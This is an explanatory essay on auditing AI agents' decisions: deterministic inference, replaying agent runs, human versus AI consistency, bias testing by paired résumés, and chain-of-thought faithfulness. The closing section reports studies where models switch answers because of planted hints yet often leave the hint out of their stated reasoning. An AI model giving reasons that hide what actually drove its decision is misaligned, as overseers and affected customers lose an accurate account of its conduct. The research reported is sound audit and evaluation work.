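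Firms that run an open model on their own machines can now get repeatable outputs from free software. *Batch Invariance*, part of the manual for the widely used serving program vLLM, describes a mode for this on Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips that is still in beta. vLLM also has a version for Huawei's Ascend chips. *Deterministic Inference*, from the rival program SGLang, describes a similar mode that also works with random sampling, so that a given seed always produces the same answer, although different seeds produce different ones. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that in 50 trials of the hardest test, SGLang's normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs and its deterministic mode produced one.

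Estimates of how much deterministic settings slow a model down vary widely. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of 34% for a small model on a single chip. Xin and colleagues tested larger models spread over four chips, where the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Their own method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model, describes batch-invariant routines with minimal overhead. If such methods reach ordinary serving software, speed will no longer be a good reason to give up exact reruns. An insurer could also save money by using the deterministic mode only for claims, where it doesn't matter if a letter takes twice as long to write.

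Companies that rent out their own models promise less. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* offers outputs that are "(mostly) deterministic" if the customer fixes the seed and every other setting. Each response includes a fingerprint of the serving system, which changes when OpenAI alters its servers' numerical configuration. OpenAI says this may happen a few times a year, and that responses can occasionally differ even when the fingerprints match. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that some variation is "not uncommon" when the fingerprints match. Documentation for LangChain, a software library, describes the seed for Google's Gemini as a best effort without a guarantee.

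Some providers are removing these controls. A user reports in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that OpenAI has marked the seed as deprecated in its older interface and left it out of the newer one. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 no longer accepts a temperature or similar settings. The *anthropic_utils* code in the Griptape library applies the same restriction to later Opus models and to Sonnet models from version 5. OpenRouter ignores a temperature sent to Opus 4.7 without warning the customer, so an insurer's log could record "temperature: 0" for a refusal that the model sampled at random.

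### Agents add more ways to differ

Rerunning an agent exactly takes more than rerunning its language model exactly. Hydari and Iqbal list the places where two runs can diverge, most of them outside the model. The table applies their list to the pneumonia claim.

| Source of difference | In the pneumonia claim | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tokens | A different word in the working text | Same seed and settings |
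| Model serving | A busier server, a new chip or a new model version | Batch-invariant serving, same hardware and version |
| Assembly of the prompt | A stored note about inhalers that did not exist the first time | Save the whole prompt, including memory and the list of tools |
| Surrounding software | A timeout that triggers a retry or sends the claim to an employee | Same software version, rules and timing |
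| Tools and data | A policy database that someone has since updated | Recorded or frozen tool results |

Small differences accumulate because each tool call's result goes into the prompt for the next step. If the agent searches the medical records for "asthma" in one run and "respiratory" in another, it may retrieve different pages and have different evidence from then on.

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), an IBM study, distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent queries the real systems again, from a controlled replay, in which it receives frozen data. A live rerun shows what the customer would be told today. To investigate the original refusal, the insurer needs a controlled replay, because otherwise a changed policy database could explain any difference in the result. The insurer can't just play back the old tool results in order, because the agent may make a query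 it didn't make the first time, and the software needs a rule for answering it. The insurer also has to undo any changes the first run made, or the agent may find a record of the first refusal.

### What counts as the same result

Khatchadourian analysed 2,957 recorded runs of agents on two invented financial tasks. In one, the agent investigated an alert about a transaction and chose to escalate it, dismiss it or investigate further. In the other, the agent chose whether to repair, escalate or quarantine faulty data records. Each task had 50 cases. Models on IBM's own machines ran each case eight times, and models that IBM rented online ran each case three times.

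The study measures an agent's unanimity, U, which is the share of cases in which all k of the agent's runs give the same result. The score depends on what counts as the same result. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's scores on the faulty-data task at five levels of comparison.

| What must match | Unanimous cases | What a mismatch could reveal in the refused claim |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | 84% | One run refuses and another pays |
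| The set of tools used | 56% | Only one run consults the medical team |
| The order and number of tool calls | 26% | One run searches the medical records twice |
| The details sent to each tool | Not measured | The agent searches for a different condition |
| The results that came back | Not measured | The same search returns different records |

Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs for 42 of 50 cases, but it followed the same sequence of steps in only 13. Some of those differences are harmless, such as two lookups in reverse order, but others would matter to an auditor. In a case about a negative trade price, all three runs ended in quarantine, but only the first called the tool that escalates the record to a person. An insurer that compared only the final letters would not notice if just one run had escalated the case.

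A different model, GPT-OSS 20B, showed the reverse pattern. It repeated its sequence of tools on 92% of the transaction alerts but its decision on only 86%, so repeating the same steps does not guarantee the same decision.

The number of runs also affects the score. Suppose an agent refuses a claim 90% of the time and pays it 10% of the time, independently on each run. The chance that three runs all refuse is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, and the chance that all three pay is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so three runs agree 73% of the time. Eight runs agree only about 43% of the time. A vendor could therefore make its agent look more stable by testing it fewer times. In the IBM study, this favoured the rented models, which ran only three times, yet each of them repeated its sequence of steps less often than both tool-using models on IBM's own machines.

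That comparison is not a fair test of renting, because the models on IBM's machines ran at temperature zero with a fixed seed, while the requests to Claude left the temperature out by mistake. The log recorded it as zero, but ordinary random sampling may explain much of Sonnet 4's 26%. Also, when the study's software could not find a decision in a model's answer, it filled in a default, which for faulty data was "quarantine", so some of the apparent agreement may come from that default.

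The models are also old. Sonnet 4's identifier is dated May 2025, and the others include Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 2.5. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran the same two kinds of task on GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 in July 2026, three times per case, and this time recorded the details of every tool call. On average, 94–95% of runs matched the most common decision for their case, but only 45–52% matched the most common path when the details and results of each call also had to match.

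The newer figure of 94–95% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 84%, which counts only unanimous cases. A case that splits two to one scores zero on that measure but 67% on the newer one. If nearly all the splits were two to one, 94–95% agreement would correspond to unanimity in roughly 83–85% of cases, about the same as Sonnet 4's rate. Models became far more capable in that period, but these tests provide no evidence that their decisions became more repeatable.

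Khatchadourian also tested whether comparing repeated runs would reveal an incomplete log. He took 48 recorded runs that agreed perfectly and deleted the first tool call from each record. The records still agreed perfectly, even when he deleted every tool call. If the insurer's software never logs the blocked payment, the logs from a hundred reruns will match and all omit it.

### Replaying the checks without the model

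An auditor can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping the model's judgement fixed and rerunning only the ordinary software around it. Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Before Profitable*, did this with QuantHarness, a system in which AI agents turn a written request into a tested share-trading strategy. One model, the Judge, proposes whether to accept the finished strategy, and ordinary software checks the evidence before the proposal takes effect. To replay an acceptance, the researchers rerun the technical checks and the test on past market data, then reuse the Judge's saved proposal. The replay succeeds if it produces the same outcome for the same strategy.

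The researchers gave an AI auditor 44 run records in three forms, with the same number of lookups for each. When the files were organised by stage and linked to one another, the auditor found all the evidence it was asked for, and all 44 decisions could be replayed. It found 43% of the evidence when the same files were in no particular order, and 28% when it had only the final files. None of the decisions could be replayed in either case.

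The gap is so large partly because a replay counts only if every part succeeds, so one missing file makes it fail. An auditor with unlimited time might have done better with the unsorted files. The researchers also built the system they were testing, and they used records from a single experiment. Even so, auditors rarely have unlimited time. The practical advice is to have the software link each file to the step that used it when it saves the file, which is easy to do.

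For the refused claim, the insurer could keep the agent's finding that the cough was a respiratory condition and rerun the search for the exclusion, the check on the agent's authority and the calculation of the payment. This would show whether the refusal followed from the finding, but not whether the agent would make the same finding again.

### Updated and retired models

Many disputes begin months after the decision, and by then the provider may have updated the model, sometimes without changing its name. One of the identifiers in the IBM study ends in "latest", which can refer to different weights from one month to the next. Even when a name always refers to the same version, the provider can change the chips and software that run it. Customers can detect such a change from OpenAI's fingerprint, but they cannot use it to go back to the earlier configuration.

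Providers also retire models. A customer who rents a model has no copy of its weights, so once the provider retires it, nobody outside the company can rerun its decisions. The law may still require the insurer to keep the log of the refusal, but the log alone isn't enough to rerun the decision.

Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* shows why running a decision again on a model's successor is a poor substitute for running it on the original. Opus 5.5 runs at medium effort by default, while Opus 5 ran at high. At the same effort setting, it tends to produce more reasoning per step than Opus 5. It also rejects some requests that Opus 5 accepted, including any that force it to use a particular tool. If Opus 5 refused the pneumonia claim and Opus 5.5 approves it, the insurer has learnt how the new model handles the claim but very little about why the old one refused it.

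Anthropic has also made it harder to resume an old run partway through. Each block of reasoning from Opus 5.5 is tied to the model and the conversation that produced it. If the customer switches to a model that can't read the block, Anthropic's interface drops the block and the request still succeeds. The interface also checks whether anything before the block has changed. An auditor might want to open the recorded run just before the decision, delete the inhaler from the medical records, and see whether the agent still refuses. The edit would fail this check if the original reasoning were left in place, so the auditor would have to run the claim again from the start.

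An insurer that runs an open model can keep its own copy of the weights, so it can still use the model after the developer retires it. To rerun a decision, it also needs the same version of the serving software and the same kind of chip, because Thinking Machines Lab cautions that changing either may change the results even when the routines are batch-invariant. Hatta (2026) asks for much more in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*. He argues that outsiders should be able to rebuild the model from its training data and code, down to identical weights, because otherwise they cannot check how it was made. Rebuilding would help show whether someone had tampered with the training, but it isn't necessary for rerunning one refusal.

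An insurer that rents its model should have a contract that states how long the provider will keep each version available, and whether the provider will rerun past decisions on request after that. Until such terms are common, the insurer can rerun a sample of decisions while the model is still available and store the results with the original records. These reruns would at least show how stable the agent's decisions were at the time.

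### What a matching rerun proves

Suppose the insurer has done all this, and the rerun reproduces the refusal letter exactly. The match is strong evidence that the record contains everything needed to produce the letter. It is also evidence of which model was used, since a different model would be very unlikely to produce the same page of text. An outside auditor with the weights could run this check without trusting the insurer or the provider. But Xin and colleagues point out that such checks don't work on ordinary servers, where a mismatch may only reflect a difference in how busy the server was. A failed rerun on such a server is therefore weak evidence of tampering.

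Even an exact match does not show that the record is genuine. An employee could invent a claim file listing four inhalers and run the agent on it, and the resulting log would rerun perfectly. The auditor still needs to check the file against the hospital's copy or an independently held hash.

A fixed seed can also hide how close the decision was. Suppose the agent would refuse the pneumonia claim with 60 of 100 possible seeds and pay it with the other 40. If the insurer always uses seed 42, and that seed leads to a refusal, every rerun will refuse the claim, and the decision will look more certain than it was. An auditor should rerun the claim with the original seed to check the record, and then with many other seeds to find out how much the result depended on the choice of seed.

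Even when many runs agree, a later run may differ. In a test of 100 runs, an agent that pays a claim 3% of the time will refuse it every time in about one test out of twenty. Khatchadourian therefore treats agreement between runs as an observation under stated conditions, not as proof that future runs will match.

Repetition also doesn't make a decision right, since, as he notes, "a constant wrong answer has perfect agreement". But an error that repeats exactly, such as treating every inhaler as proof of a respiratory condition, is easier to investigate than an intermittent one. Engineers can change one line of the prompt, run the claim again with everything else fixed, and see whether the refusal disappears.

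## How consistently people and AI systems decide like cases

Engineers can give an AI agent the same claim again with everything else fixed, but nobody can do this with a human claims handler. Besides remembering the first decision, the handler may have learnt from other claims since, or may guess that someone is checking their work and take more care than usual. Any of these could explain a different second decision.

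Researchers use two substitutes. In a disguised retest, they measure how often a person repeats a decision by presenting the same case again after a gap, without mentioning that the person has seen it before. In a panel, they measure how far people differ from each other by giving the same case to many people who decide it separately.

### Fingerprint examiners who judged the same prints twice

A fingerprint examiner compares a mark from a crime scene with a print from a known person. The examiner can decide that the two came from the same finger, that they came from different fingers, or that the comparison is inconclusive. Examiners rely on expertise and have no numerical threshold, so some of these decisions are a matter of judgement.

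Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 examiners who had each compared about 100 pairs of prints in an earlier study. About seven months later, each examiner received 25 of the same pairs without knowing they were repeats. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions. Most of the changed decisions became inconclusive. When retested on 265 pairs they had correctly identified, examiners identified 236 again, reached no conclusion on 20 and wrongly excluded 9.

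Examiners repeated 92% of the identifications they had rated medium or easier, but only 69% of those they had rated difficult. The researchers had chosen challenging pairs, so the rates in everyday work may be higher. A laboratory may also have a second examiner check the result.

Seven months is long enough for examiners to forget a print, but also for their skills or standards to change. Such changes seem to have mattered little, because some examiners saw the same crime-scene mark twice within days and were only slightly more consistent. They gave the same answer on whether the mark was good enough to identify someone 92.2% of the time, compared with 89.7% after seven months. Ulery and colleagues attribute much of the inconsistency to borderline cases, in which an examiner has to choose one of a few fixed answers to a question of degree.

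### The same case in front of many people

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues studied underwriters, the employees who price policies, at a large insurance company. In Kahneman's account, which Conversable Economist (2019) reproduces, the company wrote realistic, routine cases, such as insuring a financial firm against fraud, and about 50 underwriters each put a dollar value on a case. To compare two underwriters, the researchers divided the difference between their prices by the average of the two. Insurance Thought Leadership, a trade site, gives the example of premiums of $9,500 and $16,700, which differ by $7,200 and average $13,100, so the gap is 55%.

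According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, claims adjusters at one company differed by a median of 43% in what they would pay on identical claims. The firm's executives had expected a median gap of about 10% in the audit. On a loss of around £4,200, a 43% gap would mean one adjuster paying £3,300 and another £5,100.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with the fingerprint results, because two underwriters may differ by 55% on the price and still both agree to insure the firm, while fingerprint examiners choose from only a few answers. The audit also covered only one company, but it suggests that managers can be badly wrong about how consistent their staff are.

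In a 1977 study, William Austin and Thomas Williams surveyed 47 judges about the same cases. For one burglary, the recommended sentences ranged from 30 days in jail with a $100 fine to five years in prison, as quoted in Econlib's review of *Noise*, a 2021 book by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein.

For *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, Partridge and Eldridge (1974) sent 50 federal judges about 30 case files each over six weeks. Twenty of the files were real cases with the names and other identifying facts changed. In the most serious case, sentences ranged from 3 to 20 years. At least six judges gave 15 years or more and at least six gave 5 years or less, so the range did not come from just two eccentric judges. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges did not all agree on whether the defendant should go to prison at all. Parole would have narrowed the gap in time served, but not removed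 it.

Partridge and Eldridge found very few judges who were consistently harsh or consistently lenient. Almost all were relatively severe in some cases and relatively lenient in others, in no pattern that the researchers could explain. *Noise* calls this kind of variation "pattern noise". The book distinguishes it from "level noise", in which one person is harsher than another overall, and "occasion noise", in which the same person decides differently on different days.

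Replacing a team of claims handlers with one AI agent removes the level and pattern noise between the handlers, because the same weights and prompt apply to every claim. Occasion noise remains if the software picks tokens at random. Any odd pattern in the agent's own decisions now applies to every customer.

Studies that ask people to decide invented cases may overstate how inconsistent people are. A University of Cambridge article reports that Uhl, a doctoral student who studies sentencing, calls answers to hypothetical cases "cheap talk" because they have no consequences for the judge or any defendant. A busy judge who skims the file may seem inconsistent through inattention. The insurance cases were also invented, although pricing such cases was the underwriters' ordinary work.

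### Language models on the judges' cases

Some researchers have given language models the same case files that judges had already ruled on. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, repeated an experiment by Klerman and Spamann, who had asked 61 US federal judges to decide which state's law applied in an invented car accident case. A driver had severely injured his friend, and a court had set her damages for pain and suffering and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law did not cap them.

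Klerman and Spamann made eight versions of the case by varying where it was set, where the accident happened and which of the two people was more sympathetic. Half the versions were set in Wyoming, where a firm rule applies the law of the state in which the accident happened. The others were set in South Dakota, where a looser standard applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both people lived. Each judge decided one version. Posner and Saran ran OpenAI's GPT-5 on each version 25 times with different seeds, for a total of 200 runs.

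In all 200 runs, GPT-5 gave the answer counted as correct in the experiment, while the judges did so 52% of the time. The judges' choices were not random, although guessing between the two possible answers would also be right about half the time. They chose Nebraska law, which gave the victim full compensation, in 69% of cases, although it was the correct answer in only 54%. In one South Dakota version, about four in five judges chose Nebraska law, so they were fairly consistent with each other even though that answer was scored as wrong.

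Posner and Saran aren't sure that it was wrong. The South Dakota standard allows other choices, and some judges may have made them because they thought the cap unjust. If so, the gap between GPT-5 and the judges is partly a disagreement about how strictly a judge should read the law, which greater consistency wouldn't settle.

The comparison is also between one decision-maker and 61. Posner and Saran accept that repeated runs are closer to asking one individual the same question many times than to assembling a panel. To get something more like a panel, they tried other models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, OpenAI's GPT-4o 90%, its o4-mini 79%, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 75%. Llama 4 Scout and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 50%. Based on these figures, a court's or insurer's choice of model could matter as much as which judge a defendant gets.

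The most recent models in the test were the most consistent. Posner and Saran cite work by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme on an older generation of models, some of which changed their answers on up to half of a set of legal disputes when asked the same question repeatedly, even at a temperature of zero. But GPT-5's perfect score comes from a case with a fairly clear legal answer. It is little evidence of how GPT-5 would handle a borderline question such as the customer's cough, the kind of question on which the fingerprint examiners contradicted themselves.

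### Changing one thing at a time

A panel can show that people disagree, but not what they are responding to. Researchers can find that out through paired testing, the design used in the audit studies of landlords, by comparing decisions on two versions of a case that differ in only one attribute.

With people, the tester usually has to give each version to a different group, because anyone who saw both would notice the change. Partridge and Eldridge did this with ten of their files. In one, the defendant pleaded guilty in half the copies and was convicted at trial in the other half. The judges disagreed about how to treat some of the features tested, but this disagreement did not noticeably widen the spread of their sentences.

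An experiment on a war crimes appeal found a much larger effect. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) gave GPT-4o a case that 31 federal judges had decided in an earlier study by Spamann and Klöhn. The defendant was either a remorseful man who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who mocked the tribunal, which should have made no legal difference. When precedent supported the conviction, the judges upheld it 100% of the time for the unrepentant man but only 40% of the time for the remorseful one. GPT-4o upheld it in 96% of runs for one defendant and 100% for the other. The judges never mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so reading those reasons would not have revealed the effect.

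The 31 judges were divided among four versions of the case, so each percentage reported for them is based on only a few people. GPT-4o's task was also easier in one respect, because it worked from its own summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent, which were too long for it to use in full. Law students who decided the same case behaved more like GPT-4o than like the judges. This result also leaves open whether following the precedent more closely makes a better judge.

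A tester can give a model both versions as often as needed. For the pneumonia claim, the insurer could change only the customer's name and run each version 100 times. If the agent refused the claim 60 times under one name and 62 times under the other, chance would easily explain the difference. If it refused 60 times and 90 times, the name almost certainly mattered. The insurer could not distinguish these two cases by running each version only once.

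In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) used paired testing on AI systems that screen job applicants. They wrote 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India, starting from a suitable candidate for each job and removing required qualifications or adding desirable ones. Four open models judged each résumé 20 times at a temperature of zero. In a separate test, they made 80 versions of each résumé that differed only in the name, and compared surnames associated with India's protected castes and tribes with other surnames.

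The researchers found no statistically significant effect of surname on scores or shortlisting, but some individual gaps were large. When an IT résumé lacked two required qualifications, one model gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78, although both had scored 85 on the full version. Other gaps favoured the protected group. The researchers picked out these examples afterwards, and with so many versions some large gaps would occur by chance. An applicant who lost 23 points would still have a fair complaint, even if nobody could show bias against a group.

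The order of the résumés had a much clearer effect. When the models compared two candidates, all four chose the stronger candidate more often when that person's résumé came second. Two of them chose the stronger candidate less than half the time when that résumé came first. A model can also be consistent because its decisions don't reflect something important. MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score for a software engineer from 72.0 to 59.5 when the résumé no longer listed three required qualifications, but it still shortlisted every version of the résumé every time.

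In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue that discrimination is easier to detect in an algorithm than in a person. A rejected applicant who suspects a human recruiter of discrimination has to infer a motive from ambiguous evidence, and the recruiter may not know the real reason either. With an algorithm, an investigator can examine the training data and the outcome its designers chose to predict, and can test the algorithm by resubmitting the same applicant with one attribute changed. People still make the important choices, but they make them when they design the system, and those choices can leave records. The argument depends on the law requiring firms to keep the data and the algorithm and to let investigators use them.

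Kleinberg and colleagues mainly considered tools that predict an outcome from a defined set of data, such as an applicant's grades and years of experience, where an investigator can vary each input in turn. A language model takes free text as input, so an investigator cannot test every possible wording of a hospital report. Posner and Saran cite research in which small changes in wording produced markedly different answers to legal questions. An agent that treats "inhaler" and "puffer" alike may still respond differently to a brand name that nobody thought to test.

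Changing a surname can also change the region or religion it suggests, not just the caste. A difference in scores therefore shows that the name mattered but not what the model associated with it. Field studies with human recruiters have the same problem. Posner and Saran checked for such hidden effects by telling GPT-5 that it was in an experiment and directly asking it to consider sympathy, and it still followed the law in every run.

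The argument still holds within these limits. A tester cannot show a recruiter 80 copies of the same résumé under different names and expect an honest reaction to each, but can run that test on a language model in an afternoon. The result applies only to the wording, prompt and model version tested.

### How many tests rule out a rare error

Suppose an agent wrongly refuses 1 claim in 1,000. The chance that it decides any one claim correctly is 0.999, and the chance that it decides 3,000 claims in a row correctly is

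0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05

If the insurer tests 3,000 claims and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1 in 1,000, because any higher rate would produce no errors less than 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after a test with no errors is 3 divided by the number of cases, so 300 cases with no errors only rule out error rates above about 1%. One error in the 3,000 claims would raise the limit to about 1.6 in 1,000.

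The calculation assumes that the test claims are a random sample of those the agent will handle, and that the agent stays the same afterwards. Running one claim 3,000 times would not meet the first assumption. GPT-5's 200 correct runs put its error rate below about 1.5% on the eight files in the experiment. If each file counts as one test, the same method allows an error rate of up to 31% on other files. The true rate could be even higher, because the eight files were versions of one dispute and not a random sample.

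No one could test a person on 3,000 cases. The 30 or so files in the sentencing study were about half a year's sentencing for a federal judge, so 3,000 would take 50 years. An agent could finish 3,000 claims quickly, but someone has to know the right answer to each. Ulery and colleagues knew which prints came from the same finger. Insurers can't be as certain about a disputed exclusion and would have to rely on expert reviewers, who also disagree. Roy and colleagues asked 15 experts to check the résumés in their study, and the average agreement score was 81%. If the reviewers are wrong about 1 claim in 100, their answers can't establish that the agent is wrong about only 1 in 1,000.

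### When one flaw affects every case

An average error rate also doesn't show whether errors occur together. Suppose an insurer decides 10,000 claims a year and on average gets 1% of them wrong. If the errors are independent, each claim has a 1% chance of being decided wrongly, whatever happens to the others. At the other extreme, the agent has a 1% chance each year of having a flaw that makes every decision wrong, such as an update that makes it misread the start date of every policy. In the table, each wrong decision is assumed to cost £4,200.

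| | Independent errors | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors a year | 100 | 100 |
| Errors in a particular year | 80–120 in 95% of years | None in 99% of years, 10,000 in the rest |
| Cost in a particular year | Usually £340,000–£500,000 | Nothing, or £42 million |
| Checking 100 random files | 63% chance of finding at least one error | Any file reveals the flaw, if there is one |
| Putting it right | Find and correct each wrong decision | Fix the agent once, then reopen 10,000 claims |

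The insurer would probably notice a flaw that affects every claim quickly, but a flaw that affects only a particular kind of claim is harder to notice. If 1% of customers have a doctor who writes "puffer", and the agent refuses all of them, the insurer again sees about 100 errors a year. The total looks like ordinary scattered mistakes, but the same customers are refused every time, and giving the claim to the agent again won't help them. If several insurers rent the same model, those customers may also be refused after they switch insurers.

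In the car accident case, GPT-4.1 scored 50% overall, close to the judges' 52%. But it was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming, where a human judge would have had a fair chance of deciding correctly. Posner and Saran suggest that the model always applied the law of the state where both people lived, whatever the local rule.

People share errors too, because they share training, guidance and difficult cases. In the original fingerprint study, 85% of the examiners wrongly excluded at least one matching pair, and they often made this mistake on the same pairs. The six wrong identifications, by contrast, were all on different pairs. When examiners in the retest saw their own wrong exclusions again, they repeated 30% of them. Ulery and colleagues estimate that a different examiner would have made the same mistake 19% of the time, so a check by a colleague catches more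 errors than a second look by the same examiner.

Running an AI agent a second time is like having the same examiner look at a claim again, except that the agent has learnt nothing in between. A second model may be a better check, but only if it tends to make mistakes on different claims. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the same outcome in every version of the car accident case. Their agreement is reassuring if the experiment's answers were right, but two models with the same flaw would also have agreed. To find out whether the models share flaws, an insurer has to collect claims that one model got wrong and count how often the other gets them wrong too.

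## Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The judges in the war crimes appeal never mentioned the sympathy that seems to have swayed them. The letter refusing the pneumonia claim cites the inhaler, but it doesn't show whether the inhaler led to the refusal. Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasons describe what produced a decision. Researchers test it in much the same way with people and with AI systems, by changing something that might affect the decision, seeing whether it does, and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

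### Explaining a choice after making it

In the 1970s, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

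The researchers made this finding by accident while trying, without success, to influence shoppers with smells. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) reports it along with several planned experiments. In one, students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one. People can therefore blame something that had no effect on their judgment, in addition to overlooking real influences.

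Another experiment suggests where such explanations come from. Students read a scene from a novel, some with a particular descriptive passage and some without it. The passage had no detectable effect on the scene's emotional impact. Students who had read it said it had increased the impact, and the others predicted that it would, to almost the same extent. Both groups seem to have relied on a general idea of what moves readers. A claims handler who explains a refusal may likewise be giving the reason any experienced handler would expect.

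Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some shoppers may have denied that position affected their choice to avoid looking silly, and that their experiments don't show that people can never explain themselves accurately. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, argues that sceptics confuse the process of deciding with its psychological causes, and that introspection should be judged only on how accurately it reports the process. That may be a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help an auditor who wants to know the causes.

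Philosophers and psychologists call this kind of explanation confabulation. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, defines it as sincerely offering an explanation that the relevant evidence does not support. She gives the example of a company director who says she hired Tim over Arya because he was more confident and had more experience, although the two were equal on both counts. The director believes her explanation and may be unaware of a bias that affected her choice.

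### Reasons for choices people never made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch people giving false explanations. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of each person's 15 choices, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and then asked why the person had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when counting those they mentioned afterwards.

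In most of the other cases, they defended a choice they had not made. Independent raters found these explanations just as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some people cited a feature that only the face they had rejected had. A few were evidently still thinking of the face they had chosen. One of them praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

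Choice blindness also occurs with opinions that people presumably care about more. Before Argentina's 2015 presidential election, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues ran an online survey in which they moved some of the participants' answers to the opposite side of the scale (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 2017). Participants accepted 55% of the 4,848 altered answers, but they reported less confidence in those than in their real answers, which suggests that some of them sensed a problem.

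More recent evidence suggests that many people notice the swap but don't mention it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran two computer versions of the experiment, one with colour photographs and one with faces, with 64 people. Participants reported a little over half of the swaps at the time. The researchers then explained the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet. Participants identified 83% of the photograph swaps they had not reported and 29% of the unreported face swaps, or about 66% of the two combined. Their pupils also widened, a common sign of surprise, when a swapped picture appeared, whether or not they said anything. Many said they thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the swaps were part of the experiment.

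Grassi and colleagues conclude that people who show choice blindness, seeming not to notice that their choice was swapped, have often noticed but are reluctant to say so. The evidence is strong for photographs but much weaker for faces, which the original experiment used. Participants also identified 44 unswapped face pairs as swapped, so some of their correct identifications were probably guesses. People may behave differently when a person hands them a card than when a computer shows them a picture.

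People who notice a swap but don't mention it can still give false reasons. Ten people in the photograph experiment noticed a swap but never reported one, and eight of them said they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen. By Bortolotti's definition they weren't confabulating, because they knew they hadn't chosen that picture, but a listener would have heard the same kind of false explanation. An auditor who shows a claims handler a refusal letter and asks why she sent it could get a fluent defence of a letter that a colleague wrote. It would be safer to ask what she remembers before showing her the letter.

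### Planting a hint in the prompt

Researchers call a model's working text its chain of thought. This text may not show how the model reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought and found that about 22% contained methods or safety arguments that depend on it doing so.

To test the assumption, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the working text mentions it. Suppose the model switches to the hinted answer on 40 of 100 questions and mentions the hint on 10 of those. Its faithfulness rate is

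10 / 40 = 25%

The 60 questions where the hint had no effect are left out, because there was no influence to report. The hint corresponds to the position of the stockings.

A 2025 study by Chen and colleagues found a rate of about 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, according to Barez and colleagues. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied the same design to 12 open models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The table gives the 2025 results and a selection of Young's.

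| Model | Year of study | Influenced answers whose working text mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2026 | 74.8% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 2026 | 39.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2026 | 68.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2026 | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 2026 | 89.9% |

DeepSeek-R1's rate nearly doubled between the two studies, probably in large part because the tests differed. Young's hints were more explicit and his criteria for a mention were broader. The provider may also have updated the model. The rate also depends on how the text is judged. Young's main method used another language model as the judge and gave an average of 69.7%. A second method searched for telltale phrases, sent only unclear cases to a panel of models, and gave 82.6% for the same answers. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh under the first method and first under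 the second. An insurer should therefore be wary of a vendor that advertises a single faithfulness score.

How often models mentioned a hint also depended heavily on the kind of hint. They mentioned a leaked answer key in 79.4% of the answers it influenced, but a professor's opinion in only 53.9%. The lowest rate was 35.5%, for a hint that the model had given a particular answer in an earlier conversation. An insurer might create a similar situation by having its agent reconsider a complaint with the original refusal in the prompt. The agent might refuse again because of the earlier refusal, and its working text might discuss only the inhaler.

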